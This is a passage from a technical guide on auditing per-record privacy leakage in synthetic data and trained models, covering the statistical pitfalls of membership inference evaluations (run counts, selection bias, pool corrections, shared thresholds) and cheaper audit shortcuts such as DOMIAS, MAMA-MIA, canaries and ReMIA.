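Write n for the number of runs on each side, with and without the row. If the release reveals nothing about the patient and no two runs get the same score, her measured AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{6n}} .$$

If a record's true AUC is 0.5, the standard error of its estimated AUC is 0.073 with 32 runs that include the record and 32 that leave it out, and 0.018 with 500 of each. The error is a little smaller for exposed records, about 0.014 for a true AUC of 0.8 with 500 runs of each kind.

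Guépin, Krčo and colleagues measured this error directly. For ten Adult records and the generator Synthpop, they repeated the whole evaluation ten times at each of several sizes, from 100 to 2,000 runs. They chose 1,000 runs, 500 on each side, because the standard deviation of a record's AUC had fallen to 0.01 by then. The formula gives 0.01 only for records with an AUC near 0.9, so an auditor who expects less exposed records should plan for a standard deviation of 0.018. Evaluating one record took 1.2 to 4.2 hours of processor time, depending on the generator and dataset.

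Two independent estimates that are each typically off by 0.018 will typically differ by about 0.026, even if the true values are equal. In the comparison of the traditional and model-seeded games, the typical difference in AUC ranged from 0.04 to more than 0.1, depending on the data and the generator. Chance could therefore account for much of the smallest difference but very little of the largest.

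Estimating a true positive rate at a low false positive rate requires far more runs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 runs without the patient produce one false positive on average, and often none or two. With 10,000 runs the auditor expects ten, give or take three, so she knows the false positive rate only to within about a third. The study of CIFAR-10 images with 20,000 models, described earlier, had about 10,000 runs without each image. Guépin, Krčo and colleagues had 256 test models for their image classifier and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%.

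An auditor who reports a very low false positive rate from too few runs will usually overstate the leak. Suppose the hospital makes 500 runs without the patient and sets the cut just above their highest score. It observes no false positives, but the next run without her has a 1 in 501 chance of scoring higher than all 500, so the true false positive rate averages 0.2%. If the scores with and without her row follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the attack identifies her in 3.0% of the runs that include her at that rate, but would identify her in only 1.8% at a claimed rate of 0.1%.

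### Choosing the record and the threshold on the same runs

If the hospital picks a patient in advance, chance is as likely to lower her AUC as to raise it, but if it tests 100 patients and reports the highest AUC, chance nearly always raises the result. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre. With 64 runs per patient and no leakage, the standard deviation of the AUC is about 0.073, so the highest AUC would be about 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.073 = 0.68.

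Choosing the threshold has the same effect. If the auditor tries every threshold and reports the one with the largest advantage, she will find a positive advantage even in pure noise. The table gives the average results for records that do not leak.

| Runs on each side | Typical error of one AUC | Highest AUC among 100 records | Highest AUC among 1,000 records | Advantage at the best cut, one record |
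|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.073 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Selection therefore doesn't explain the 54 Adult records with an AUC of at least 0.8, which were found by attacking a whole table with 500 runs on each side, but it could easily explain an AUC of 0.68 from 64 runs.

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro used 64 runs for each of 100 shortlisted records to choose their target. They warn that attacks with so few runs cannot support a confident audit, and they made 10,000 fresh runs for the record they chose, so the inflated AUC did not carry over into their results. Fresh runs cannot correct a wrong choice of record, however. If one record in the shortlist has a true AUC of 0.65 and the other 99 do not leak, the exposed record ranks first only about one time in three. If its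 true AUC is 0.8, it ranks first about 97% of the time. A small first round is therefore good at finding badly exposed records but poor at ranking the rest, so the largest exposure an auditor later confirms may be lower than the largest in the table.

Choosing the threshold on a separate set of runs also avoids this bias. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro split their 10,000 runs this way and rotated the roles so that each fifth served once as the test set. The same applies to the choice of attack. The synthetic-text auditors who reported the best of 32 scores should have picked the score on one set of releases and measured its AUC on another.

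Jebreel and colleagues show that setting the threshold on the attacked model's own scores can make false positives look much rarer than they are. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on CIFAR-10 models, each with about 25,000 non-members. That rate allows a quarter of one image, so a threshold that meets it on the model's own scores allows no false positives, and every version of LiRA appeared to make none. When they took the threshold from other models trained in the same way, with measures against overfitting, the main version had an average false positive rate of 0.033%, 33 times the target. The standard deviation across models was 0.47%, so a few models with very high rates account for most of this average. The true positive rate hardly changed, falling from 0.25% to 0.22%.

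### Drawing every dataset from the same pool

The traditional game assumes an unlimited supply of new patients, whereas an auditor usually has one pool of real records and draws every dataset from it. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the target easier to detect than it would be with fresh data. Because the datasets overlap, their statistics vary too little, so variation among the other patients' records masks the target less well.

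The total of the hospital's bills shows how large the effect is. Suppose each dataset has N records from a pool of N₊, drawn without replacement. Let σ² be the variance of one bill, and c the covariance between two bills in the same dataset. If a dataset contained the whole pool, its total could never vary, so

$$0=N_+\sigma^2+N_+(N_+-1)\,c,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=-\frac{\sigma^2}{N_+-1}.$$

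Drawing one high bill leaves fewer high bills for the other draws, which is why the covariance is negative. The total of N bills then has the variance

$$N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\,c=N\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{N-1}{N_+-1}\right)\approx N\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{N}{N_+}\right).$$

Independent draws would give Nσ². The factor f = 1 − N/N₊ is the *finite population correction* from survey statistics.

In the earlier example, the target's bill was $2 million and the total of the other bills had a standard deviation of about $2 million, which gave an AUC of 0.76. If the auditor draws each 1,000-row table from a pool of 2,000, f is 0.5 and the standard deviation falls to $1.4 million. The AUC then rises to 0.84, although the patient's exposure has not changed.

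The same happens to any attack whose scores follow bell curves. If d is the distance between the centres of the curves with and without the target, and v₁ and v₀ are their variances, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v_1+v_0}}\right).$$

Multiplying both variances by f divides the number in brackets by √f. The inflation depends on how much of the pool each dataset uses.

| Share of the pool in each dataset | True AUC 0.55 reads | True AUC 0.70 reads | True AUC 0.90 reads |
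|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

A small pool exaggerates a leak only where one exists, because a true AUC of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The error matters most for audits of trained models, where shadow models are commonly trained on random halves of one dataset, as in the original LiRA experiments. Tests on synthetic tables often use a much smaller share. Guépin, Krčo and colleagues drew tables of 1,000 Adult records from a pool of 15,222, a share that would raise an AUC of 0.70 by less than 0.01.

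Jälkö and colleagues offer two corrections. The simpler one divides the measured variances by f and recalculates the AUC, which takes almost no extra computation. To get a whole ROC curve, the auditor also has to multiply each test score's distance from its own group's mean by 1/√f. This step uses the true membership labels, so it is part of the evaluation, not the attack.

The simple correction assumes that all the variation comes from the choice of records. Random training seeds and random sampling of synthetic rows also cause variation, and the size of the pool has no effect on them. The decomposed correction therefore splits the measured variance into two parts,

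$$\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2=f\,\sigma_{\text{pop}}^2+\sigma_{\text{rem}}^2 ,$$

and estimates them by running the experiment with two different pool sizes. Suppose the variance is 1.4 when each dataset uses 10% of the pool (f = 0.9) and 1.0 when it uses 50% (f = 0.5). The difference of 0.4 over a change of 0.4 in f means that σ²_pop is 1.0, which leaves 0.5 for σ²_rem, so the variance in fresh data would be 1.5. For a patient with a true AUC of 0.70, the uncorrected estimate from the half-pool experiment is 0.74. The simple correction doubles the variance to 2.0 and gives 0.68, which is too low.

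To test the corrections, Jälkö and colleagues kept the training set at 1,000 records, varied the size of the pool, and compared the results for 100 targets with a reference in which the other records came from the whole population. They used microscope images of tissue and the Adult data. For Adult, the model was TabPFN, a pretrained neural network that predicts the labels of new rows from a table of labelled ones, without further training. In both settings, the uncorrected mean AUC exceeded the reference by more when each training set used a larger share of the pool. Both corrections largely removed this excess for the images. On Adult, the simple correction tended to make the AUC too low at large shares, while the decomposed one generally stayed closer to the reference.

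They did not test synthetic data, where the simple correction would probably overcorrect more. Suppose a generator copies the frequency of a diagnosis code that a few patients share, and publishes as many rows as it read. The number of synthetic rows with the code varies because the number of real patients with it varies and because the generator samples at random. These two sources contribute about equally to the variance, so the correction should apply to only half of it.

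The correction also applies only to the traditional game. As each dataset takes up more of the pool, the datasets become nearly identical, until only the random seed changes from run to run, as in the model-seeded game. A hospital that runs the model-seeded game on its real table does not draw datasets from a pool, so it does not need the correction.

### One threshold for many records

Few auditors can do thousands of runs per record, so many combine the scores of all records and set a single threshold. With 1,000 records and 64 models, the auditor has 64,000 scores, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the combined rate is the average of the records' own rates, which can differ widely.

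Suppose an auditor uses LiRA to score two patients' rows. The score distributions with and without the row are two standard deviations apart for the first patient and half a standard deviation apart for the second. If the auditor sets one threshold so that the false positive rate averages 1%, the rate is 2% for the first patient and practically zero for the second. The attack then identifies the first patient in 48% of member runs and the second in almost none, an average of 24%. With a separate threshold for each patient, set to give a 1% false positive rate, it identifies the first in 37% and the second in 3%, an average of 20%.

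The combined figure is higher because a single threshold on the likelihood ratio allows more false positives on the records where they gain the most true positives. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule has a higher average true positive rate at the same average false positive rate. The combined figure is correct for the whole collection, but it overstates what the attack achieves when every patient has the same false positive rate. It can also distort a comparison between two generators if their records differ in how widely the scores spread.

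Jälkö and colleagues correct this by rescaling each record's scores before combining them. They subtract the mean of the record's "out" scores, divide by their standard deviation, and flip the sign if members score lower than non-members. If the scores are normally distributed, the rescaled "out" scores have the same distribution for every record, so one threshold gives all records the same false positive rate. The offline version of LiRA already does this.

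The reference is the average of each record's own true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, computed with 4,096 shadow models. As the number of shadow models grew, the combined scores overestimated this reference in every setting, while the rescaled scores stayed close to it, even with only 64 models. The rescaling fails in the rare-code example, where the "out" count is always zero and so has no spread to divide by. The result is also still an average over records.

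### Lists of exposed records that change between runs

An auditor who wants to protect the most exposed patients may run the attack once and take the records it flags. Another run can flag different records, even with the same attacked model and auxiliary data, because the attack itself is randomized. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) measures the agreement between such lists by their Jaccard similarity, the number of records on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

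Jebreel and colleagues ran the full LiRA experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, with 256 models each time, changing only the random seeds. They flagged an image if the attack identified it in at least one model trained on it, at a target false positive rate of 0.001%. Two runs had about half of their flagged images in common. All twelve runs together flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 of these (7.6%) were flagged in every run. Adding four different training configurations lowered this share to 2.5%.

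The twelve-run figure makes the lists look less stable than they are. An image that the attack flags in 90% of runs has only a 28% chance of being on all twelve lists, so the similarity falls as runs are added, even for records that are reliably exposed. The agreement of one half between two runs is a better guide for an auditor who will run the attack once.

Ranking the images by exposure gave steadier results. Jebreel and colleagues scored each image by the gap between its typical likelihood ratio in models trained with it and in models trained without it. Across all 50,000 images, the rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.83. The top 1% was less stable, with two runs sharing 330 of 500 images on average, but 90% of the images that dropped out stayed in the top 6%. An auditor looking for the top 1% could therefore take the top 5% or so from one run and test those records again.

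The same distinction applies to language models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports attacks on about 17 million texts, each of which was in the training data of about 64 models. On average, the attack recognised a text as a member in 54% of the models that had trained on it. The paper describes the individual verdicts as highly unstable, which is unavoidable at a rate of 54% because two verdicts on a typical text will disagree about half the time. A record's exposure is the probability that the attack recognises it. Flagging records from one release treats a single random verdict as a measurement of that probability.

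### An audit with 4,000 draws

Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these errors in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*. They audit PrivTab, a relative of TabPFN that adds Gaussian noise to its summary of the private table, and compare it with TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, which have no privacy protection. The released model they audit is a predictor, but the design would also suit a generator.

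Their data were 1,014 records from a study of maternal health risk. They drew 4,000 subsets of 507 records, arranged so that every record was in exactly 2,000 of them, and used the same subsets for all the models. For each record, they fitted bell curves to the model's confidence in the correct label with and without the record in the subset, applied the simple pool correction with f = 0.5, and calculated an AUC with its own 95% interval. They could draw this many subsets because PrivTab takes about ten milliseconds to process a table.

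| Model | Mean AUC of a record | AUC at the 95th percentile of records | Highest AUC the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivTab, μ = 0.05 | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.514 |
| PrivTab, μ = 0.4 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.611 |
| PrivTab, μ = 1.6 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.871 |
| TabPFN v3 | 0.686 | 0.864 | none |
| TabICL v2 | 0.708 | 0.977 | none |

With this many draws, chance moves one record's AUC by only about 0.006. At the strictest setting, the 95th percentile of 0.513 is hardly more than chance would produce, so it is not evidence that any record leaked. The high values for TabPFN and TabICL are far outside the range that chance would produce.

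Alrawajfeh and colleagues summarise the worst case by reporting the highest lower limit among all the records' intervals for attack accuracy. They acknowledge that this limit does not have 95% coverage. Each interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value, so about 25 of the 1,014 would do so, and choosing the highest limit tends to pick one of these. The usual remedy is to widen the intervals until all 1,014 hold at once with 95% confidence, which takes 4.1 standard errors on each side instead of 2. For the AUCs, this would add only about 0.013 to each side. With 64 runs per record, the same remedy would require a measured AUC of about 0.8 before the auditor could conclude that a record leaked at all.

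In this audit, the simple pool correction makes PrivTab look somewhat safer than it is, because it inflates PrivTab's own noise along with everything else, even though that noise does not depend on the pool. The possible error is small, since the mean AUC at μ = 1.6 would be about 0.55 without any correction instead of 0.533, and the right figure lies between the two. TabPFN's figures may also be slightly low, because the simple correction gave too low an AUC for that type of model on Adult.

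### What a per-record report should state

A reader can judge an estimate for one patient only if the report gives the following information.

- How the auditor chose the record, and from how many candidates.
- Whether the private table stayed fixed or changed between runs, whether the game replaced or removed the target, and what the attacker could see.
- The number of runs with and without the record, and whether the auditor used separate runs to choose the record, train the attack, set the threshold and measure the result.
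- An interval for the AUC or the error rates, and whether it allows for the number of records tested.
- For a true positive rate at a low false positive rate, the number of false positives actually observed.
- The size of the pool behind the datasets, the share that each dataset used, and any correction.
- Whether the threshold was specific to the record or shared with others, and in the second case whether the auditor rescaled the scores first.
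- How much the estimate, and the record's place in the ranking, changed when the auditor repeated the experiment with new random seeds.

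## Can leakage be estimated without hundreds of training runs?

The full method needs a lot of computation and data. For each shadow-model attack on a single record, Scassola and colleagues ran the generator 1,200 times and used 20 to 74 times as much extra data as the generator trained on. Some generators are also slow. In *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, Private-GSD, which improves a table through thousands of small random changes, took 387 days of processor time to produce 500 shadow tables of 10,000 rows.

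The auditor uses some of the runs to train the attack and the rest to measure how often it is right about the target. An attack that needs no training eliminates the first set of runs. To eliminate the second set as well, the auditor has to pool many records from one or two releases, and the result then describes those records as a group.

### Distance to the closest record

The most popular shortcut needs only one synthetic table. For each synthetic row s, the auditor finds the nearest row in the private table D, and the *distance to the closest record* (DCR) is

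$$\text{DCR}(s)=\min_{x\in D} d(s,x).$$

The distance d usually adds the straight-line distance over the numerical columns to the number of categorical columns in which the two rows differ. The auditor measures the same distance for a *held-out set* of real records that the generator never saw. The release passes if the 5th percentile of the synthetic distances is at least as large as that of the held-out distances. The idea is that synthetic patients should be no closer to the real ones than other real patients are.

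An attacker can also measure the distance from one target to the nearest synthetic row and answer "member" if it is small. In the 24 tests that Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro ran on ordinary tables, the query-based attack caught 16 violations, and this distance attack caught only 7 of them. For the nine it missed, its AUC was about 0.5, while the query-based attack's was at least 0.95. In those cases, the nearest synthetic row was about as far from the target whether or not the generator had trained on the target's record.

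Like the distance score for ranking exposed records, this measure counts every column equally, so it misses such leaks. Suppose the table has 17 categorical columns and the patient with the unique diagnosis code is otherwise ordinary. Some synthetic row will probably match her in 14 columns even if the generator never saw her. A row that has her code and matches her in nine other columns proves that she was a member, but it is further away, so the distance to the nearest row does not change. The same thing happened with the one person in Adult from "Holland-Netherlands". The synthetic rows with that country were not the closest to the target, and every table in that experiment passed the test.

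The percentile test can also miss leaks about individual patients. With 1,000 synthetic rows, the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th smallest distance, so a generator could output 49 real patients' rows unchanged and still pass. Some auditors therefore also count identical rows, which would detect the copies but not the rare code.

*The DCR Delusion* tested a strict version that combines distances, ratios of distances and identical rows. In seven of nine combinations of dataset and generator, every synthetic table passed, although attacks on many records reached an AUC of 0.6 or more. With a Bayesian network on the UK census, 12% of the tables failed, but the attack did equally well when those tables were left out. With a Bayesian network on Adult, moving the percentile anywhere between 0 and 10% did not change whether any table passed. All 20 tables from two kinds of diffusion model also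 passed. For most of these models, an attack on the synthetic rows identified more than 5% of the members without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members. Guessing would identify about 0.5%.

According to *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024), the measure also overstates the risk when real records naturally lie close together, because a synthetic row may be near a real one that hardly influenced it. Comparing with held-out records corrects for some of this, since they lie in the same clusters.

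### Comparing two densities

DOMIAS, an attack by van Breugel and colleagues, also needs only the published table, plus a reference sample from the same population. For a target x, it calculates

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)},$$

where each p is an estimate of how densely the rows of that table cluster around x. A routine check-up has a high density in both tables and a ratio near 1. If rows like the target's make up 2 in 1,000 synthetic rows but only 1 in 10,000 reference rows, the ratio is 20, which suggests that the generator has copied too much from her row.

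The result depends on how the attacker estimates the densities. In *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every row and adds up the bumps, took a few seconds, while a neural network took about nine hours. With either method, DOMIAS was no better than guessing in the main experiment, which used differentially private generators and 1,000-row tables.

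DOMIAS is one of 13 attacks in the software library that *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides for auditors who know nothing about the generator. In tests on 48 datasets and nine generators, even the most successful attack had the highest AUC on only a quarter of the synthetic tables, so the paper recommends running all of them and reporting the strongest result. That result had a correlation of only 0.225 with a common version of the closest-record measure, which therefore accounts for about 5% of its variation.

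Reporting the strongest of many attacks inflates the estimate. For a dataset of 1,000 records, the design used by Ward and colleagues leaves 100 non-members for the test. The highest AUC among a dozen independent attacks that all guess at random would then average about 0.55, and the best of them would identify about 3% of the members without a false positive. Ward and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.59 for their generators, with 3% to 5% of members identified. Many of their datasets are larger and the attacks are not independent, so chance explains less than this calculation suggests, but the lowest figures are still weak evidence of a leak.

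### Planting known leaks

One way to test a privacy metric is to create a leak of known size and see whether the metric responds. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. They mixed copies of the training records into unrelated real records, raising the share of copies in steps from 0% to 100%. They overtrained generators until the error on unseen data was twice its minimum. They also varied the ε of two private generators from 1 to 100.

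Each metric runs from about 0 (no risk) to 1. The table shows the results at the largest planted leak. RealTabFormer is a generator based on the language model GPT-2.

| Planted leak | Metric | Adult | Texas hospitals | 1940 US census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training records copied | Closest record | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All training records copied | DOMIAS | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| RealTabFormer overtrained | Closest record | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
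| RealTabFormer overtrained | DOMIAS | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The closest-record measure did well here because it detects copies of whole rows, which is how the data leaked in this test. A rare category planted in otherwise unremarkable rows would have been a harder test. DOMIAS hardly responded on the Texas data even when the release contained the whole training set, probably because density estimates become unreliable with many columns, and this table had 28. The private generators produced such unrealistic tables that their results show little about the metrics.

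Scassola and colleagues also planted copied records. If a release contains a share p of the training records and nothing else related to them, the best attack identifies those records and guesses about the rest, so its AUC is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. On Adult, DOMIAS stayed close to this limit and did much better than in the other study. The two studies used different table sizes and set-ups, and an auditor should test a density estimator on a planted leak before trusting a low score from it. Both teams include researchers at Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data.

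### Using knowledge of the generator

*Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* introduces MAMA-MIA, an attack that keeps the density ratio but uses only the statistics the generator measures. Generators such as MST and PrivBayes reproduce the frequencies of only certain combinations of columns, so an attacker who knows which combinations the generator selected can ignore the rest.

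1. She runs the generator 50 times on samples of her auxiliary data and stops each run as soon as it has selected its combinations.
2. She counts how often the generator selected each combination F, for example age with income in 48 of 50 runs. The count is the weight w of that combination.
3. For a target t, she compares how common the target's values are in the synthetic and auxiliary data, and adds up the weighted ratios:

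$$\zeta(t)=\sum_{F} w_F\,\frac{\hat p_{\text{synthetic}}(t_F)}{\hat p_{\text{auxiliary}}(t_F)} .$$

t_F stands for the target's values in the columns of F. The same 50 runs can be used for any number of targets. The table compares this attack with the query-based attack from the TAPAS toolbox, for generators with an ε of 10 and private tables of 1,000 rows.

| Generator | TAPAS attack, 4,000 shadow tables | MAMA-MIA, 50 shortened runs |
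|---|---|---|
| MST | AUC 0.60 in 43 hours | AUC 0.61 in 14 minutes |
| PrivBayes | AUC 0.57 in 6.4 hours | AUC 0.58 in 11 seconds |
| Private-GSD | AUC 0.50 after several days | AUC 0.61 in 6 minutes |

Each AUC is an average over 30 trials with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so chance could explain the differences for MST and PrivBayes but not the one for Private-GSD. The savings in computation are real in all three cases, even though the researchers had already reduced the computation the TAPAS attack usually needs. They did this by placing each of the 32 targets in a different half of the shadow tables, so they could use one set of runs for all the targets.

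The attacker needs to know the generator and its settings, and in these experiments her auxiliary data included the private records among many others. The targets were chosen at random, so the AUCs give little information about outliers. A data holder can weaken the attack by choosing MST's column combinations by hand, because the shadow runs can reproduce only automatic choices.

### Many canaries in one run

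Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proposed auditing a differentially private procedure with a single run. The auditor makes up many canary records and flips a fair coin for each. She adds the canaries whose coins land heads to the data, runs the procedure once, and guesses from the output which canaries were included. She performs the experiment on many records at once instead of repeating it for one record.

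Before the release, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. Differential privacy with δ = 0 lets the output change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the chance that a guess is right is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The guesses are not independent, since they all come from one output. Even so, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to exceed any given number than a binomial count with one trial per guess and this probability of success.

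Suppose the auditor guesses 90 of 100 canaries correctly. A binomial with 100 trials gives 90 or more successes with a probability of 5% when the success probability is 0.836. At 95% confidence, therefore,

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\ge 0.836,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{0.836}{0.164}\approx 1.6 .$$

The bound would be 3.5 with 100 correct guesses out of 100, and 5.8 with 1,000 out of 1,000. The auditor may also skip canaries for which the evidence is weak, and only the guesses she makes count.

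The main limitation is that canaries can hide one another. Suppose the hospital publishes the exact number of its patients, which has no finite ε under add/remove adjacency. In a repeated game with one canary, an attacker who knows the other patients is always right. With 100 canaries in one run, the published number shows only how many are in the data. If 54 are, the attacker does best by guessing "in" for all 100 and gets 54 right. This result is typical and gives a lower bound of 0 on ε.

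Many canaries can leave separate traces in the millions of parameters of a large neural network, but few can do so in a handful of published counts. In a synthetic table, the auditor could give each canary its own invented diagnosis code, but 100 new codes among 1,000 patients would change the table she wants to test. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro considered the one-run methods available in 2024 specific to DP-SGD and found it unclear how to apply them to generative models. They also noted that the methods' bounds are not tight.

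### Held-out people as a control group

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) adapts the one-run idea to synthetic data without canaries. The data holder assigns each real record at random to a training set or a held-out set and runs the generator once on the training set. The auditor then looks for *disclosures*, details that are rare in the real data and reappear in the synthetic data, such as one customer's phone number. If the detail belongs to a held-out person, the paper calls it a *phantom disclosure*, because the generator cannot have learned it from that person's record. Phantom disclosures can arise because the generator has learned which area codes are common, for example, or because the person's details were in a language model's original training data.

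Researchers fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on documents about finance and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic documents. These contained 763 personal details that each belonged to only one person, 492 from the training set and 271 from the held-out set. Comparing the synthetic documents only with the training data would have given a count of 492 leaks. But the data was split evenly between the two sets, so coincidence should produce about as many matches in each, and more than half of the 492 were probably coincidental. When the researchers asked a larger model to rewrite job postings without personal details, 116 of the 121 matches came from the training set, which coincidence cannot explain.

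If each record goes into the training set with probability p, the generator satisfies ε-differential privacy and the attacker answers "member" r times, the number of correct answers is bounded by a binomial with r trials and the success probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-\varepsilon}} .$$

For p = ½ this equals e^ε/(1 + e^ε), as with canaries. Because one person can account for several matches, Amin and colleagues use a more cautious formula when they count details instead of people. For the job postings it gives a training share of at least 0.836, as in the canary example, so ε is again at least 1.6. In rewritten newspaper comments, 1,358 of 1,368 matching word sequences came from the training set, but they found no significant leak with this formula. The sequences overlap, so one copied passage can produce many matches.

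A score based on similarity of meaning detected much more leakage in those comments, with an AUC of 0.93 and a bound on ε of 5.3. After fine-tuning with DP-SGD at an ε of 10, none of the tests found a significant leak. This is not strong evidence of safety, because some of the datasets had so few matches (26 personal details in the financial one).

The method needs no shadow models and no access to the generator, but the data holder must control the random split and leave the held-out people out of the release. Amin and colleagues tested it only on text. It could work for tables, but the number of rare details would limit the result. Suppose 20 patients each have a unique diagnosis code, and ten of them are in the training set. The synthetic table contains six of those ten patients' codes and none of the held-out patients' codes. An auditor who guesses that those six patients were in the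 training set is right every time. Six correct guesses out of six give a lower bound on ε of only 0.43, even if the generator copies frequencies without noise and so has no finite ε.

### Two runs instead of 1,200

Scassola and colleagues proposed ReMIA (Relative Membership Inference Attack), in which the attacker tries to determine which of two datasets a record was in, rather than whether it was in the data.

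1. The auditor splits the private records into two groups of equal size and, if she wants larger training sets, a third group that both sets share.
2. She runs the generator once on each training set.
3. She trains a neural network to tell the two synthetic tables apart and continues until it has almost memorised them, with an AUC of 0.99.
4. She applies the network to the real records in the two groups, which it has never seen. Its AUC in assigning them to the right training set is the score.

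If the generator had learned only general patterns, the two synthetic tables would differ only by chance, and the network would do no better than guessing on the real records. A hospital with 1,000 patients can train on two sets of 500, or on two sets of 667 that share 334 patients. Either way, each set is smaller than the one used for the actual release. Ward and colleagues found that generators tend to leak more when trained on less data, so the score may be somewhat too high.

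Scassola and colleagues compared ReMIA with shadow-model attacks on two targets from each dataset, the most unusual record and one whose unusualness was typical. The table shows mean AUCs on Adult for training sets of 1,000 rows.

| Generator | Shadow models, most unusual record | Shadow models, typical record | ReMIA | DOMIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
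| Synthpop | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| CTGAN | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Across three datasets and several generators, ReMIA's rank correlation was 0.91 with DOMIAS, 0.64 with the attack on the typical record, and only 0.17 with the attack on the most unusual one. That last attack's AUC averaged 0.16 higher than ReMIA's. The 0.17 is imprecise because it rests on 21 combinations with one record each, and the true correlation could be moderate. But ReMIA averages over all records, so there is no reason to expect it to follow the worst case. ReMIA therefore suits a hospital comparing generators before choosing one, but could mislead a hospital that wants to protect its outliers.

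### Which shortcuts apply to one named record

| Shortcut | Generator runs | What else it needs | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest-record test | 1 | Held-out records | The release as a whole |
| DOMIAS | 1 | Reference data | An average over records, with a score for each |
| MAMA-MIA | 1, plus about 50 shortened | Auxiliary data and knowledge of the generator | An average over records, with a score for each |
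| One run with canaries | 1 | Invented records | A lower bound on the procedure's ε |
| Held-out control group | 1 | A random split of the data | A lower bound on the procedure's ε, and a list of matches |
| ReMIA | 2 | Up to as many extra records as in one training set | The generator, averaged over records |

None of these results estimates one patient's exposure. DOMIAS and MAMA-MIA can give her a score, but a high score from one release may be due to chance, and the AUC measures only how well such scores separate members from non-members in general. The held-out method can show that her phone number is in the synthetic text, but in the financial documents slightly more than half of such matches were probably coincidences, and the output does not show which ones.

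Auditors can still use the scores that need little compute in a record-specific game, which saves the runs needed to train the attack. Suppose the hospital wants to test 100 patients with the model-seeded game, using 500 releases with each patient and 500 without. It can reuse the 500 releases that include everyone, so testing takes 500 + 100 × 500 = 50,500 runs. Training shadow-model attacks with 1,000 runs per patient would add 100,000. DOMIAS would add none and MAMA-MIA about 50, though a weaker attack may miss leaks that a shadow-model attack would find.

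## How much could an attacker learn about a person from a measured leak?

Suppose an audit of the hospital's generator finds that an attack returns "member" for 20% of the releases made with a certain patient's row and for 1% of those made without it. If an insurer runs the attack on the published table and gets "member", how much the insurer should believe that result depends on how likely the patient was to be in the data before the attack was run. The harm to her depends on what being in the data reveals about her.

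### From error rates to belief

Bayes' rule combines the two error rates with what the attacker believed beforehand:

$$\text{odds after a "member" answer}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} .$$

A "member" answer multiplies the odds that she was in the data by 20, where the odds are the chance that she was a member divided by the chance that she was not. In the privacy game, a fair coin decides membership, so the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 20 to 1, which makes the answer right 95% of the time. Outside the game, the starting odds can be much lower. If the insurer tests a list of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data, the attack flags about 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 others. A "member" answer is then right 20 times in 119, or 17% of the time.

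A low prior probability of membership protects a patient only if the attack produces false positives. In the example of the generator that copies column frequencies, a synthetic row with a diagnosis code that only one person has proves she was in the data, even if the attacker had put the chance at one in a million. Suppose an auditor knew only that the attack made 630 true positives in 1,000 runs with her record and no false positives in 1,000 runs without it. The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate could then be as low as about 160, which would raise a 1% chance of membership to only 62%.

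Differential privacy caps the ratio for every attack. If δ = 0, no release can multiply the odds by more than e^ε.

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 36% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.6% | above 99.9% |

The 17% from the measured attack has no such force, because a better attack on the same release might do more.

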